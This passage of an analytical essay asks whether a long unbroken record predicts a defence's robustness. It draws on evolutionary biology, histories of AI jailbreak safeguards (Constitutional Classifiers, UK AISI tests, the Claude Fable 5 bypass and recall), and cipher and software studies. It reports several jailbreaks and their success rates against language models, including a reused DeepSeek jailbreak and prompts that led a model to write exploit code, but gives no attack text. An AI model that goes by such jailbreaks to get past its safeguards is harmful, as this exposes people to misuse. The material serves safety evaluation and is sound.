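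His explanation is known as the Red Queen hypothesis, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who must keep running to stay where she is. If foxes become faster, slow rabbits die and the rabbits become faster too, so the foxes are no better fed than before. *Running with the Red Queen* describes the result as constant evolution with no rise in average relative fitness. Each species keeps improving, but so do its competitors, predators and parasites, so its risk of extinction does not fall.

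If safeguards behaved in this way, a company could improve its defences for two years and still be as likely to suffer a break in the next month as it was at the start. It would still need to keep improving them to avoid falling behind attackers. Van Valen's species correspond to safeguards that their owners keep updating. A filter that nobody updates is more like a species that has stopped evolving while its predators continue to evolve, so its risk of being broken should rise.

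The Red Queen does not rule out the Lindy effect, however, because a constant hazard can still produce one if nobody knows its value. In *Taxonomic Survivorship Curves* (1979), Van Valen restated his law and noted that the characteristic risk varies between groups. He also showed that pooling two groups with different constant risks makes risk appear to fall with age, because members of the more vulnerable group mostly die out early. In his simulations, the apparent fall was hard to detect when the groups were equally numerous and their extinction rates differed by less than a factor of about three.

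A useful Lindy effect is still possible. Suppose half of filters have a 4% hazard per month and the other half 10%. The average hazard among the survivors falls from 7% at the start to about 5% after two years. The survival curve might look almost straight, but an old filter would be safer than a new one.

Later fossil evidence is mixed. Žliobaitė (2024), in *Laws of macroevolutionary expansion*, tested the law on fossil mammal species and found constant extinction risk in the six largest orders, which include rodents, carnivores and primates. But *The Red Queen Revisited* (2008) reports that among marine genera (groups of closely related species), the risk falls with age in most periods.

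The difference between species and genera could explain part of this disagreement. In 1975 the palaeontologist David Raup pointed out that if species die out at a constant rate, the survival curve for larger groups should bend. This is for much the same reason as in the family of filters, as an old genus has often had time to produce many species. This does not seem to be the full explanation, because the pattern in marine genera persists after researchers allow for the number of species in each genus and how widely they are spread.

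Tikhonov, Sneppen and colleagues (2026), in *Survivorship Bias Explains Age-Dependent Extinction in Fossil Genera*, offer another explanation. They built a model in which every marine genus receives a fixed toughness when it first appears. At each of 84 extinction events, the model adds random luck to each genus's toughness and removes the genera with the lowest totals, removing as many as actually died out. They fitted only the amount of luck. The model's predicted survival rates correlated with the real ones at about 0.95.

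The team then let toughness change with age in the model, which barely improved the fit. Older genera did survive better, as the Lindy effect predicts, but selection among genera of fixed toughness was enough to explain this. Individual lineages may still have grown tougher, because the model describes only the overall pattern. This result is still the best large-scale example of Ord's distinction between evidence of robustness and growth in robustness.

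Two fairly mild extinctions, which removed 12% and 14% of genera, did not fit the model because they killed an unusually large number of very old genera. Tikhonov and colleagues suggest that these events tested a different kind of resilience from most others. For a safeguard, the equivalent would be a new type of attack that defeats old, well-tested defences because it resembles none of the earlier attacks.

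Age sometimes becomes a disadvantage when conditions change. *Multiple drivers and lineage-specific insect extinctions during the Permo–Triassic* found no clear effect of age in two stable periods, though those estimates are very uncertain. During the end-Permian mass extinction, extinction risk rose steeply with a lineage's age. *Dinosaur biodiversity declined well before the asteroid impact* found no age effect over the Late Cretaceous as a whole, but old species died out at a higher rate during the final ten million years of decline. This may be because old lineages were well adapted to conditions that no longer existed.

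Sharks and rays show the opposite pattern. In *Global extinction events and persistent age-dependency in sharks and rays*, Kocáková, Silvestro and colleagues found that young species, especially those less than four million years old, were more vulnerable to extinction throughout the past 145 million years, in both calm periods and crises.

The fossil record therefore gives no general rule about age that transfers to safeguards. It shows that a long history among adapting rivals is compatible with no Lindy effect, a real one, or its reverse. The reversals in insects and dinosaurs are the most worrying for safeguards, because attackers deliberately look for conditions that a defence was not built for, whereas a volcanic eruption produces such conditions only by chance.

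### Repair as a source of strength

The argument so far treats survival as at most a sign that a defence was strong from the start. A defence may also grow stronger if its owners repair it after each break. Taleb's image for this, as Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* recounts, is the Hydra, the mythical monster that grows more heads the more a hero tries to harm it. Such growth can happen even in a Red Queen race with attackers. If a company removes flaws faster than attackers find new ones, the defence's hazard falls and its expected remaining life grows, for the reason Taleb originally had in mind.

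Whether this happens depends on how well the repairs work. Suppose a defence has twenty flaws, all equally easy to find, and attackers exploit ten of them in a year. If the company sees every break and repairs every flaw, ten flaws remain and the hazard halves. If it sees only five of the breaks and four of its repairs work, sixteen flaws remain, and attackers already know six of them. If an update to the model then undoes the four repairs, the defence has twenty flaws again and is worse off than at the start, because attackers know ten of them.

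The company therefore has to find out about the breaks, which is difficult when successful attackers keep quiet. Its own red team can partly solve this problem by breaking the defence before release, which teaches the company the same lessons with much less harm.

Repairs must also generalise. Blocking the exact wording of a jailbreak stops one attack, but the flaw remains if a reworded version still works. A repair can be too broad, as when Zhang and colleagues retrained a detector and it began to flag harmless pop-ups. Improvement in one domain may not carry over to others. Grok 4.5 improved on Grok 4.3 in biology but not in FAR.AI's other four domains.

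Finally, new versions have to keep the old repairs. Software companies often check this with regression tests, which rerun every past failure before each release. This is harder with a language model, because training it for one purpose can change its behaviour elsewhere. The point release after Claude Fable 5 lost most of its predecessor's gain in robustness.

Successful maintenance, rather than age, makes a jailbreak defence stronger. Suppose two companies installed the same filter two years ago, and only one has repaired it since. The filters are equally old, but only the repaired one has become stronger. If that company dismisses its security team, the filter will keep its past repairs, but we will no longer have a reason to expect further improvement. A forecast should therefore depend on whether maintenance will continue, which we cannot infer from the filter's age.

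The argument from repair also requires a different record from the original Lindy argument. Premise 5 is that no attack has broken the defence, whereas the argument from repair requires breaks that the company learned from. A company can combine the two if its red team found the breaks before release and outsiders found none afterwards. But if outsiders have broken a defence many times, its owners cannot claim that it went unbroken for those two years. They can argue only that they learned from each break, and they should be able to show this by testing the old and new versions with fresh attacks and putting equal effort into breaking each.

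### Attacks that outlast defences

Attacks are information too, so Taleb's wording applies to them at least as well as to defences. A jailbreak is often just text that anyone can copy, and it keeps working against an unchanged target without maintenance.

Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found in *Security Stress Test* that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, refused every direct request for help with weapons, cyberattacks or terrorism. But a jailbreak written for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and shared on social media worked unchanged on all of the harmful requests. This attack took about fifteen minutes of effort. Two other attacks, which took about 45 and 150 minutes, succeeded 99.6% of the time.

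DeepSeek had replaced the model, but the attack had survived. Because the weights are public, the attack may also last a very long time. DeepSeek can release a safer version, but it cannot repair the copies people have already downloaded, and the attack should keep working on those copies for as long as anyone runs them.

DeepSeek had a similar problem more than a year earlier. Fortune (2025) reported that researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 common jailbreak prompts on its R1 model, and all of them worked. TweakTown's *DeepSeek AI found to be stunningly vulnerable to jailbreaking* quotes Alex Polyakov, the head of a security company, as saying that many of the methods that worked on R1 had been public for years.

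The exposure condition also applies to attacks. An attack's survival is evidence that it is hard to stop only if somebody has tried to stop it. Struppek and colleagues conclude that any updates to V4-Pro's safeguards failed to address the public jailbreak, but DeepSeek may not have seriously tried to fix it. Old attacks often fail when developers do try, as the reused contest attacks did against recent Gemini models.

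The age of the DeepSeek jailbreak is therefore better evidence of how DeepSeek maintains its safeguards than of how good the attack is. Anyone choosing a model can easily test whether last year's public jailbreaks still work on it. If they do, the company has probably not been repairing its safeguards, and the age of those safeguards is no reason to trust them. It shows very little if the jailbreaks fail, because a company can block known wordings without removing the underlying flaw.

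## How long deployed safeguards have lasted

Companies rarely publish a safeguard's full history, from launch through attacks to the first serious break and the repair. Anthropic has come closest, with results for several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers and for the safeguards around Claude Fable 5. At each step of these histories, an observer could have used the time without a serious break to forecast how much longer the safeguard would last. The simplest forecast uses the rule from software testing, which gives a defence that has survived for t0 a chance of t0 / (t0 + t) of surviving for a further t.

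### Constitutional Classifiers

The constitution in the name is a list of plain-language rules about what a model may discuss. It might allow a question about how vaccines work but forbid instructions for growing a dangerous virus. Anthropic has a language model write many example conversations, some allowed and some forbidden, then trains classifiers on them. In the original design, one classifier checked the user's request and another checked the answer as the model wrote it, and either could stop the exchange.

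Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, first let outsiders attack a prototype. Over two months, 183 participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a universal jailbreak, defined as one method that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Nobody found one, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be usable. Anthropic then built a less strict version and invited the public to attack it for a week in February 2025. Participants spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge, and four of them got through all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak.

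An observer who counted calendar time would have seen the classifiers survive two months and given them about a 90% chance of surviving another week. An observer who counted hours of attack would have given them about a 45% chance of surviving another 3,700 hours. The second forecast was better, because the public spent more hours attacking in one week than the invited attackers had in two months. But one event is weak evidence for either method, and the prototype's record doesn't really apply to the version the public attacked, which Anthropic had deliberately loosened.

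Later attackers took advantage of the division of labour between the two classifiers. A harmful answer can look innocent to a classifier that hasn't seen the question. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe three redesigns that followed:

- A single classifier reads the answer together with the question.
- A small, cheap classifier checks everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a larger one.
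- In the January 2026 version, the first check is a linear probe, a simple calculation on the model's own internal activity that costs almost nothing to run.

Paid attackers tried to get each version to answer eight forbidden questions. The team counted a method as a high-risk break if it got answers to more than five of them, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. A universal jailbreak had to do this for all eight.

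| Version | Attempts | High-risk breaks | Attempts per high-risk break | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 53,000 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads both | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 | 1 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 114,000 | 0 |
| January 2026 version | 198,000 | 1 | 198,000 | 0 |

The number of attempts per high-risk break rises with each version, but the counts of breaks are small. If the January 2026 version were no stronger than the original design, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk breaks on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The team also changed the questions and the payments before testing the third version, so the rounds were not identical.

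That third version also shows how much a record depends on who attacks. Participants in the paid programme made 569,000 attempts without finding a universal jailbreak, so by the rule it had an even chance of withstanding another 569,000. Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks, although they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

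Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the January 2026 version of Constitutional Classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak. In February 2026, researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute reported an automated attack that got past Constitutional Classifiers, though it may not have been tested on the January version. The 1,736 hours supported a forecast only about similar attacks, not about a new kind.

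An attacker who gets past these classifiers can still get worse answers than someone using an unprotected model. Cunningham and colleagues tried two of the successful methods on a set of difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly under normal conditions, but only 49% under one method and 32.3% under the other. The team warns that attackers can probably find methods that reduce the model's ability less.

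Companies also retire filters for reasons other than attacks, which statisticians call competing risks. The 2025 system added about 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic, which limited where Anthropic could use it. The January 2026 version refuses 0.05% and needs about 3.5% of the extra computing the two-classifier design needed. When a company retires a filter because it is expensive, nobody learns how long it would have withstood attackers, so the ages of filters in use partly reflect how often their owners redesign them.

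### How long experts need

UK AISI measures safeguards by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, the experts got past one model's biological safeguards in 10 minutes, using an attack that was already public. A model released six months later took them more than seven hours and required a new attack. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* presents this as a roughly 40-fold improvement between model generations, but the figure comes from one pair of models.

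The newer model was the stronger of the two. On the day it came out, a forecast based on age would have predicted six more months for the older model and almost no time for the newer one. Hours of attack were a more sensible basis. After one hour without success, the experts could have given the newer model an even chance of surviving a second hour and a one-in-seven chance of surviving to the end of the seventh, so seven hours was a good result but not an astonishing one.

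UK AISI attributes the improvement to the effort companies put into their defences. Its best evidence is the gap between about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harms. Both sets of requests went to the same model, so the model's age and general ability can't explain the difference. Companies had added classifiers and training specifically for biological requests.

Comparisons between models support the same conclusion. Xander Davies, presenting UK AISI's results in *State of Jailbreaks*, reported that some recent models took about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others about five hours, depending on the company. UK AISI also compared models' scores on a standard science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. The scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). More capable models tended to resist slightly better,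 but the difference was nowhere near a factor of 40.

The institute does not publish what each company spent, so its argument that investment explains the gap between five hours and 10 minutes rests partly on ruling out other explanations. It also says that dangerous biological requests have fewer harmless uses than many other requests, so a company can block them more broadly without annoying its customers. This may explain some of the gap.

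UK AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested. If a model goes two years without a publicly known break, probably either no team as skilled as UK AISI's has attacked it, or one has and didn't publish the result.

In 2026, UK AISI tested the launch version of Claude Fable 5 and found a jailbreak for single questions about software vulnerabilities within a few hours, according to SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*. After about two days, the testers had extended it to tasks with several steps, though they did not complete any long malicious task. The institute warned against comparing these times with its earlier ones, because it had little time to test and was adapting its methods to a new kind of test. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that UK AISI did not test Mythos 5.1 before its release in September.

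### Three days of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It is the public version of Mythos 5, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has classifiers that look for cybersecurity requests and pass them to a weaker model, which was Claude Opus 4.8 at launch.

SC Media reports that the safeguards had already faced about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours in a public bug bounty, in which Anthropic paid people for the flaws they found. Participants found two narrow jailbreaks, both on simpler tasks that also have legitimate uses, but no universal one. In Anthropic's own automated tests, attacks succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% against Opus 4.8.

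Three days after the launch, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the order cited national security without giving details, and that it understood the concern to be a method of bypassing the safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the method to a report by researchers at Amazon. Their prompts had led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit it.

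Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities when Anthropic tested them. All eight models it tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from the previous year, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic also argued that the industry would have to stop releasing models if one narrow jailbreak were enough to justify a recall.

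Part of this reply depends on how Anthropic set its classifiers, which blocked many requests that were probably harmless to leave a safety margin around the dangerous ones. Someone could therefore bypass the classifiers without getting an answer to a dangerous request. Anthropic maintains that the Amazon researchers got through only with requests inside this margin.

The comparison with weaker models is good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report did little harm. It is weaker evidence about the method, because someone who kept trying might have used it to produce something worse. Anthropic, the main source for the government's reasons, also had an obvious interest in describing the bypass as minor. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) takes the opposite view, that Fable 5's guardrails were meant to prevent its use for cyberattacks and failed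 within days.

The bug bounty results were enough to predict what happened. Participants found two narrow jailbreaks in 1,000 hours, or one for every 500 hours of attack. Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. If one person in 100,000 had spent an hour attacking it, that would have added up to thousands of hours, enough to expect several more narrow jailbreaks at the bounty's rate. A forecaster who used hours of attack should therefore have expected a narrow jailbreak within days of the launch.

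For universal jailbreaks, the same record implied an even chance that the safeguards would survive another 1,000 hours, which the public could also have put in within days. Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak by 30 June, so the safeguards may have done better than the forecast. But the model was unavailable for about nineteen of its first twenty-two days, so counting those three weeks as survival would credit the safeguards for time when attackers could not reach the model.

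### Deciding what counts as a serious break

Fable 5's safeguards lasted three days at most if the Amazon bypass counts as a break, but if only a universal jailbreak counts, they had not failed by the time Anthropic restored the model. The same disagreement arose over a jailbreak that an AI researcher announced online soon after the launch. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the researcher had only bypassed the model's own refusals, and that the separate classifiers guarding against the worst misuse were still working.

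Soon after restoring Fable 5, Anthropic published a draft scale for settling such disputes, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak receives marks for four things:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools already available
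- how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on
- how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack
- how easily other attackers could get hold of it.

The total marks determine a provisional level, which assessors can raise, for instance if no quick repair exists, but cannot lower. If a jailbreak gets no marks for the first item, scoring stops and it is assigned level 0. The Amazon bypass would presumably get level 0, because Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same.

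Because the first item depends on what other tools can do, a jailbreak's severity can change while the safeguard stays the same. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before anyone knew of it would have been severe. Today the same jailbreak would score 0, because every vulnerability scanner detects Log4Shell.

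This is reasonable for measuring how much harm a jailbreak can do, but it makes survival a less reliable sign of robustness, because evading the same classifier in the same way could count as a break in one year but not in a later one. A rival company could improve a safeguard's record by releasing a capable model with no safeguards. A useful history would therefore record separately whether the attacker got past the safeguard and how much the attacker gained.

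Anthropic drafted the scale just after a dispute in which it had argued for a low rating, so other people should check the scale's thresholds. Even so, it would be better for everyone to agree on a threshold before the next jailbreak than to argue afterwards about whether the safeguard had failed.

### After the repair

Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also raises more false alarms during routine coding and debugging. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. But the 99% figure covers only one known technique, so it has the same limits as any static test.

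FAR.AI's mid-July test, which found no universal jailbreak in Fable 5, also used only fixed attacks, not adaptive ones. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models*, published in June, found that disguising a request by a fixed method had almost stopped working on these models. Most of the attacks that still succeeded were adaptive.

Part of the FAR.AI result soon went out of date. At launch, Fable 5 blocked almost every question about biology, which would make any classifier look robust. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) announced that the company had rewritten the constitution for its biology classifier and retrained it. The number of biology-related requests that the system passed to a weaker model fell by about 85%. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally caught dangerous requests, but the older, much stricter one produced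 July's clean record in biology. Fable 5 kept the same name and release date, so nobody could tell from its age that the classifier had changed.

Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports no evidence of a critical jailbreak in Fable 5, Fable 5.1 or Opus 5. To count as critical, a jailbreak must be universal, easy to discover and easy to use, so one that a skilled team found with great effort and kept secret might not qualify.

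Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce attacks on publicly documented flaws. It found no universal jailbreak and got no complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, however, the testers got a working attack by asking Fable 5.1 for harmless-looking pieces and using a weaker model to help turn them into one. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do as well unaided. If so, Fable 5.1 gave the attackers little in these sessions, but the sessions still show that a classifier can correctly judge every request it receives and fail to stop the larger task.

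The system card reports a policy change directly relevant to the June dispute. Fable 5.1 lets all users look for vulnerabilities in source code, which is much of what the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to do. Most of that behaviour therefore no longer counted as a safeguard failure less than three months after the withdrawal.

Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra both came out in November 2026. By early December, neither had been public for much more than a month, so a forecast based on age would be about another month for each. Gray Swan's testers had already got GPT-6.2 Astra to answer individual harmful requests, so its safeguards were unbroken only if a break requires a universal jailbreak.

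### More than a year of iteration

FAR.AI has said that the strongest safeguards come from more than a year of iteration. This is the best support in these histories for a link between a safeguard's age and its strength. Anthropic published its first Constitutional Classifiers about a year and a half before FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in Fable 5. The company also seems to have kept what it learned. The safeguards on Fable 5 use the design that Cunningham and colleagues described in January, which first checks the model's internal activity and then passes suspicious traffic to a classifier.

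The programme in this case had lasted longer than any of its classifiers, which were all recent, and in the paid tests the newest version had the lowest rate of high-risk breaks. Attackers broke one version after another and Anthropic used the breaks to design the next, so the remark fits the argument from repair much better than the argument from survival.

The length of a programme is also hard to separate from the money and people behind it. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers on its safeguards. A company that starts early probably also cares more about the problem and spends more on it. FAR.AI's main comparison covers only four companies, two with strong results and two with weak ones. Even if length of experience made no difference, the two most experienced companies would be the two strongest one time in six by chance.

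Timm and colleagues argue that the companies with weak results could have prevented the jailbreaks the researchers found by adopting methods that other developers already use and have described publicly. This is another reason to doubt that a company needs a long history of its own. If the researchers are right, a newcomer could skip much of the year by copying those methods. Its safeguards would be strong when new, and a forecast based on their age would badly underrate them.

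A long programme is still reasonable to look for when choosing between companies, because it usually means people have found and repaired many flaws. A better sign is a published series of tests, like the one for Constitutional Classifiers, in which each version faces new attacks and the company reports the breaks. Safeguards tested this way differ greatly in how much attack they faced and in how serious the break that ended each clean record was.

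| Safeguard | Exposure before the break | Break | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers, 2025 prototype | More than 3,000 hours over two months | No universal jailbreak | None needed, but Anthropic loosened it to reduce refusals |
| Constitutional Classifiers, public challenge of February 2025 | Up to 3,700 hours in a week | One universal jailbreak | Later redesigns |
| Constitutional Classifiers, later tests of the two-classifier design | 27 hours on average for each universal jailbreak | Four universal jailbreaks | One classifier that reads request and answer together |
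| Constitutional Classifiers, January 2026 version | 30 hours for the one high-risk break, out of 1,736 in total | One high-risk break, none universal; the automated attack of February 2026 may not have involved this version | Not reported |
| Older model in the UK comparison, biological misuse | 10 minutes of expert work | Universal jailbreak using a public attack | Not reported |
| Newer model in the UK comparison, biological misuse | More than seven hours of expert work | Universal jailbreak using a new attack | Not reported |
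| Claude Fable 5, cybersecurity | Thousands of hours of testing before launch, then three days in public | Narrow bypass reported by Amazon researchers | New classifier on 1 July, which blocks that technique more than 99% of the time |

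## Where long survival is better evidence: ciphers, old software and defences that hold by design

The safeguards with published histories lasted between ten minutes and a few months. Other parts of computer security have records that run for decades, and specialists rely on them. A cipher scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it, and almost any cryptographer would choose one that has been public for twenty-five years over one published last month. Code-breakers adapt at least as well as jailbreakers do, so adaptive attackers alone aren't enough to make survival worthless as evidence.

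### Why cryptographers trust an old cipher

The Advanced Encryption Standard, or AES, protects much of the world's web traffic. In 1997 the US standards agency, NIST, asked for designs to replace its ageing cipher. Fifteen candidates entered, cryptographers spent two years attacking them, and in 2000 NIST chose one by two Belgians, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. Their design became a standard in 2001 and hasn't changed since.

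AES hasn't changed, so attacks from 2004 and 2024 had the same target, and their failures form one long record. Its design is also public. Cryptographers follow Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 rule that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. If the design were secret, a long record might show only that its owners had kept the secret, and a leak could suddenly end that record.

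AES also has an exact definition of failure. An attacker can in principle try all 2^128 possible values of a 128-bit key, so a break is any method that finds the key with less work. This standard is very strict because it counts even attacks that need too much computation for anyone to run.

By that standard, AES has already failed. In 2011 Andrey Bogdanov, Dmitry Khovratovich and Christian Rechberger published a method that finds a 128-bit key in about 2^126.1 steps, roughly a quarter of the work of trying every key. A machine doing a billion billion steps a second would still need nearly three trillion years. Two years earlier, Alex Biryukov and Khovratovich had found a much bigger reduction for the 256-bit version, to about 2^99.5 steps. But their attack works only if the victim encrypts data under several keys related in a particular way, which well-designed systems don't do.

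Attacks on weakened versions are more informative. AES with a 128-bit key scrambles data in ten rounds, and cryptographers test their attacks on versions with fewer. When NIST chose the cipher, the best attack broke seven rounds in about 2^120 steps. In 2013 Patrick Derbez, Pierre-Alain Fouque and Jérémy Jean cut this to under 2^100, about a million times fewer, but did not break an eighth round. Results like these let an owner see how fast the safety margin is shrinking and replace the cipher before the margin is gone. The prompt defences that failed under continuous attack in 2026 gave much less warning.

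The cryptographers best able to break AES have good reason to try, and to publish a practical break if they find one, because it would make them famous. An intelligence agency would keep such a break secret, so the lack of a published one doesn't prove that AES is unbroken. But the US government has allowed AES for its own top-secret documents since 2003, which it probably wouldn't do if it thought a rival could read them.

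But the record covers only the algorithm. In 2005 Dag Arne Osvik, Adi Shamir and Eran Tromer recovered an AES key from a disk-encryption program by measuring for 65 milliseconds how it used the computer's memory cache. They didn't need any weakness in the cipher. A jailbreak defence is a working product, so the fair comparison is with encryption software, which has a much worse record than the ciphers it uses.

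### SIKE: eleven years, then a weekend

SIKE was designed to let two computers agree on a secret key that even a quantum computer could not recover. It satisfied most of the same conditions as AES, but it was broken in the summer of 2022.

David Jao and Luca De Feo had proposed the underlying scheme, SIDH, in 2011. It hides the secret in a chain of isogenies, which are maps between elliptic curves. Cryptographers already used elliptic curves widely. Feisty Duck's *The end of SIDH and SIKE* explains that the scheme looked promising because its keys were smaller than those of many rivals. According to *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* (Castryck and Decru, 2023), the best general attacks known before 2022 took a number of steps that grew with the fourth root of a large prime, p, on an ordinary computer, or with its sixth root on a quantum one. In the smallest version submitted to NIST,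 p has 434 bits, so an ordinary computer would have needed roughly 2^108 steps.

SIKE's supporters appealed to this record. *The Castryck-Decru Attack on SIDH* (2022) cites a 2021 paper by the cryptographer Craig Costello, "The case for SIKE: a decade of the supersingular isogeny problem". NIST had accepted 69 candidates for quantum-resistant standards in 2017, and it advanced SIKE to the fourth round on 5 July 2022.

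By the end of that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru had posted their attack. Sutherland (2022), in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*, reported that their code solved a $50,000 Microsoft challenge in less than five minutes on a single processor core. It broke the 434-bit version in under an hour and the strongest version in about 20 hours. Jao (2022), in *Key recovery attack on SIDH*, a post to NIST's mailing list, called the result legitimate and congratulated Castryck and Decru. He mentioned a possible repair but warned that "attacks always get better, never worse".

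The simple rule from software testing gives a scheme that has survived eleven years more than a 99% chance of surviving another month. One failure doesn't refute that forecast, since we would expect about one in a hundred schemes with the same record to fall each month. But the way SIKE failed is a problem for anyone who relies on a record, because the work needed to break it fell suddenly from 2^108 steps to an hour of computing.

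The attack relies on a "glue-and-split" theorem by the mathematician Ernst Kani, according to the abstract reproduced in *SIKE Broken* (2022). Kani published the theorem in 1997, fourteen years before SIDH existed. SIDH was therefore vulnerable from the start, and finding the weakness only required someone who knew both the theorem and the cryptography. Eleven years of failed attacks using other methods provided almost no evidence about whether this weakness existed.

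The attack also uses extra points on the curves, which the two parties have to exchange for the scheme to work. Earlier researchers had given some warning by using the same kind of information to break variants of SIDH with unusual settings. Their attacks didn't make the standard version any easier to break, so its security margin looked intact. Someone who asked what the earlier attacks exploited, rather than how much computation they needed, would have had better grounds for doubt.

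More people, and more kinds of people, had tried to break AES than SIKE. AES drew on ideas that cryptographers had been attacking for years, whereas SIKE relied on isogenies, whose use in cryptography Feisty Duck describes as relatively new. Taleb likewise emphasises the variety of stresses a thing has survived. Surviving a decade of attacks from one small community of specialists is probably weaker evidence than surviving five years of attacks from several communities with different training.

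### Whether old software gets safer

Ciphers are small and simple compared with most things people need to defend. An operating system has millions of lines of code and always contains some flaws, so it resembles a jailbreak defence more closely than a cipher does.

In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter (2006) asked whether software security improves with age, like wine, or spoils, like milk. They studied OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put unusual emphasis on security, across fifteen versions released over 7.5 years. For each reported vulnerability, they identified the version that introduced it. They called code foundational if it was in the earliest version they studied and had not changed since.

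Ozment and Schechter found strong statistical evidence that the rate of new vulnerability reports about the foundational code was falling. The decline was slow, and the median foundational vulnerability survived for at least 2.6 years after the study period began. Foundational code made up 61% of the lines in the latest version and contained 62% of the reported vulnerabilities, but these shares are a worse measure of whether old code was safer, because people had been able to search the old code for the full 7.5 years and much of the new code for far less.

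Later data support them. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years and added nine years of the Firefox browser. Both became more secure, but developers were not necessarily writing more secure code than their predecessors. The improvement seems to come mostly from people finding and removing old flaws, so it supports the argument from repair. An unpatched copy of OpenBSD from 1998 would be easy to attack by now.

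Not everyone found an improvement. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, examined vulnerability data and could not rule out that people keep finding holes in a given piece of software at a constant rate for years. In all of these studies, the number of reports also depends on how many people are looking, not only on how many flaws remain. If researchers lose interest in an old program, its reports will fall even though its flaws are still there.

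In *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010) used a decade of data on open-source and commercial software to study the early life of programs, from release to the disclosure of the fourth vulnerability. If attackers found the easiest flaw first, the wait for the first vulnerability should be short and the later waits longer. But in about 62% of some 700 releases, the wait for the first vulnerability was longer than the gap between the first and the second. If flaws turned up at random at a constant rate, the figure would be about 50%.

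Clark and colleagues call this early period of safety the honeymoon, and attribute it to attackers' unfamiliarity with new code. They conclude that factors outside the software affect how quickly vulnerabilities are found much more than the software's quality does. Reusing old code shortens the honeymoon, because attackers already know that code.

The two findings are compatible. A program can be fairly safe when it is new, because nobody has learned how it works, then become less safe, and then slowly improve as its owners repair it. Its hazard rate rises before it falls. This weakens the Lindy argument about jailbreak defences, since companies replace their models and classifiers every few months. Many defences may be replaced before their honeymoon ends, in which case even a perfect record would mostly reflect attackers' inexperience. On the other hand, the UK's AI Security Institute has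 broken some safeguards in minutes or hours, so a jailbreak defence's honeymoon may be quite short once skilled attackers take an interest.

In 2006, security specialists disagreed about how to interpret a program's security record. Christey (2006), in *On product vulnerability history and vulnerability complexity*, a post to the Bugtraq mailing list, objected to judging the email program Sendmail by its long history of bugs. He preferred to ask how extensively people had audited a program, who they were, and how complex the latest flaws were. Cowan (2006), in *Re*, his reply on the same list, answered that past performance is often one of the best predictors, because security changes only when something outside intervenes, such as a new maintainer. His point was reasonable for Sendmail, but AI safeguards undergo the sort of change he treated as an exception several times a year, so Christey's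 questions are more useful for them.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites, and few programs have a longer record of daily use. On 21 October 2026 its developers released emergency fixes for two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that let a stranger run code on a web server without logging in. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, writes that the flaws had been in PHP for more than a decade.

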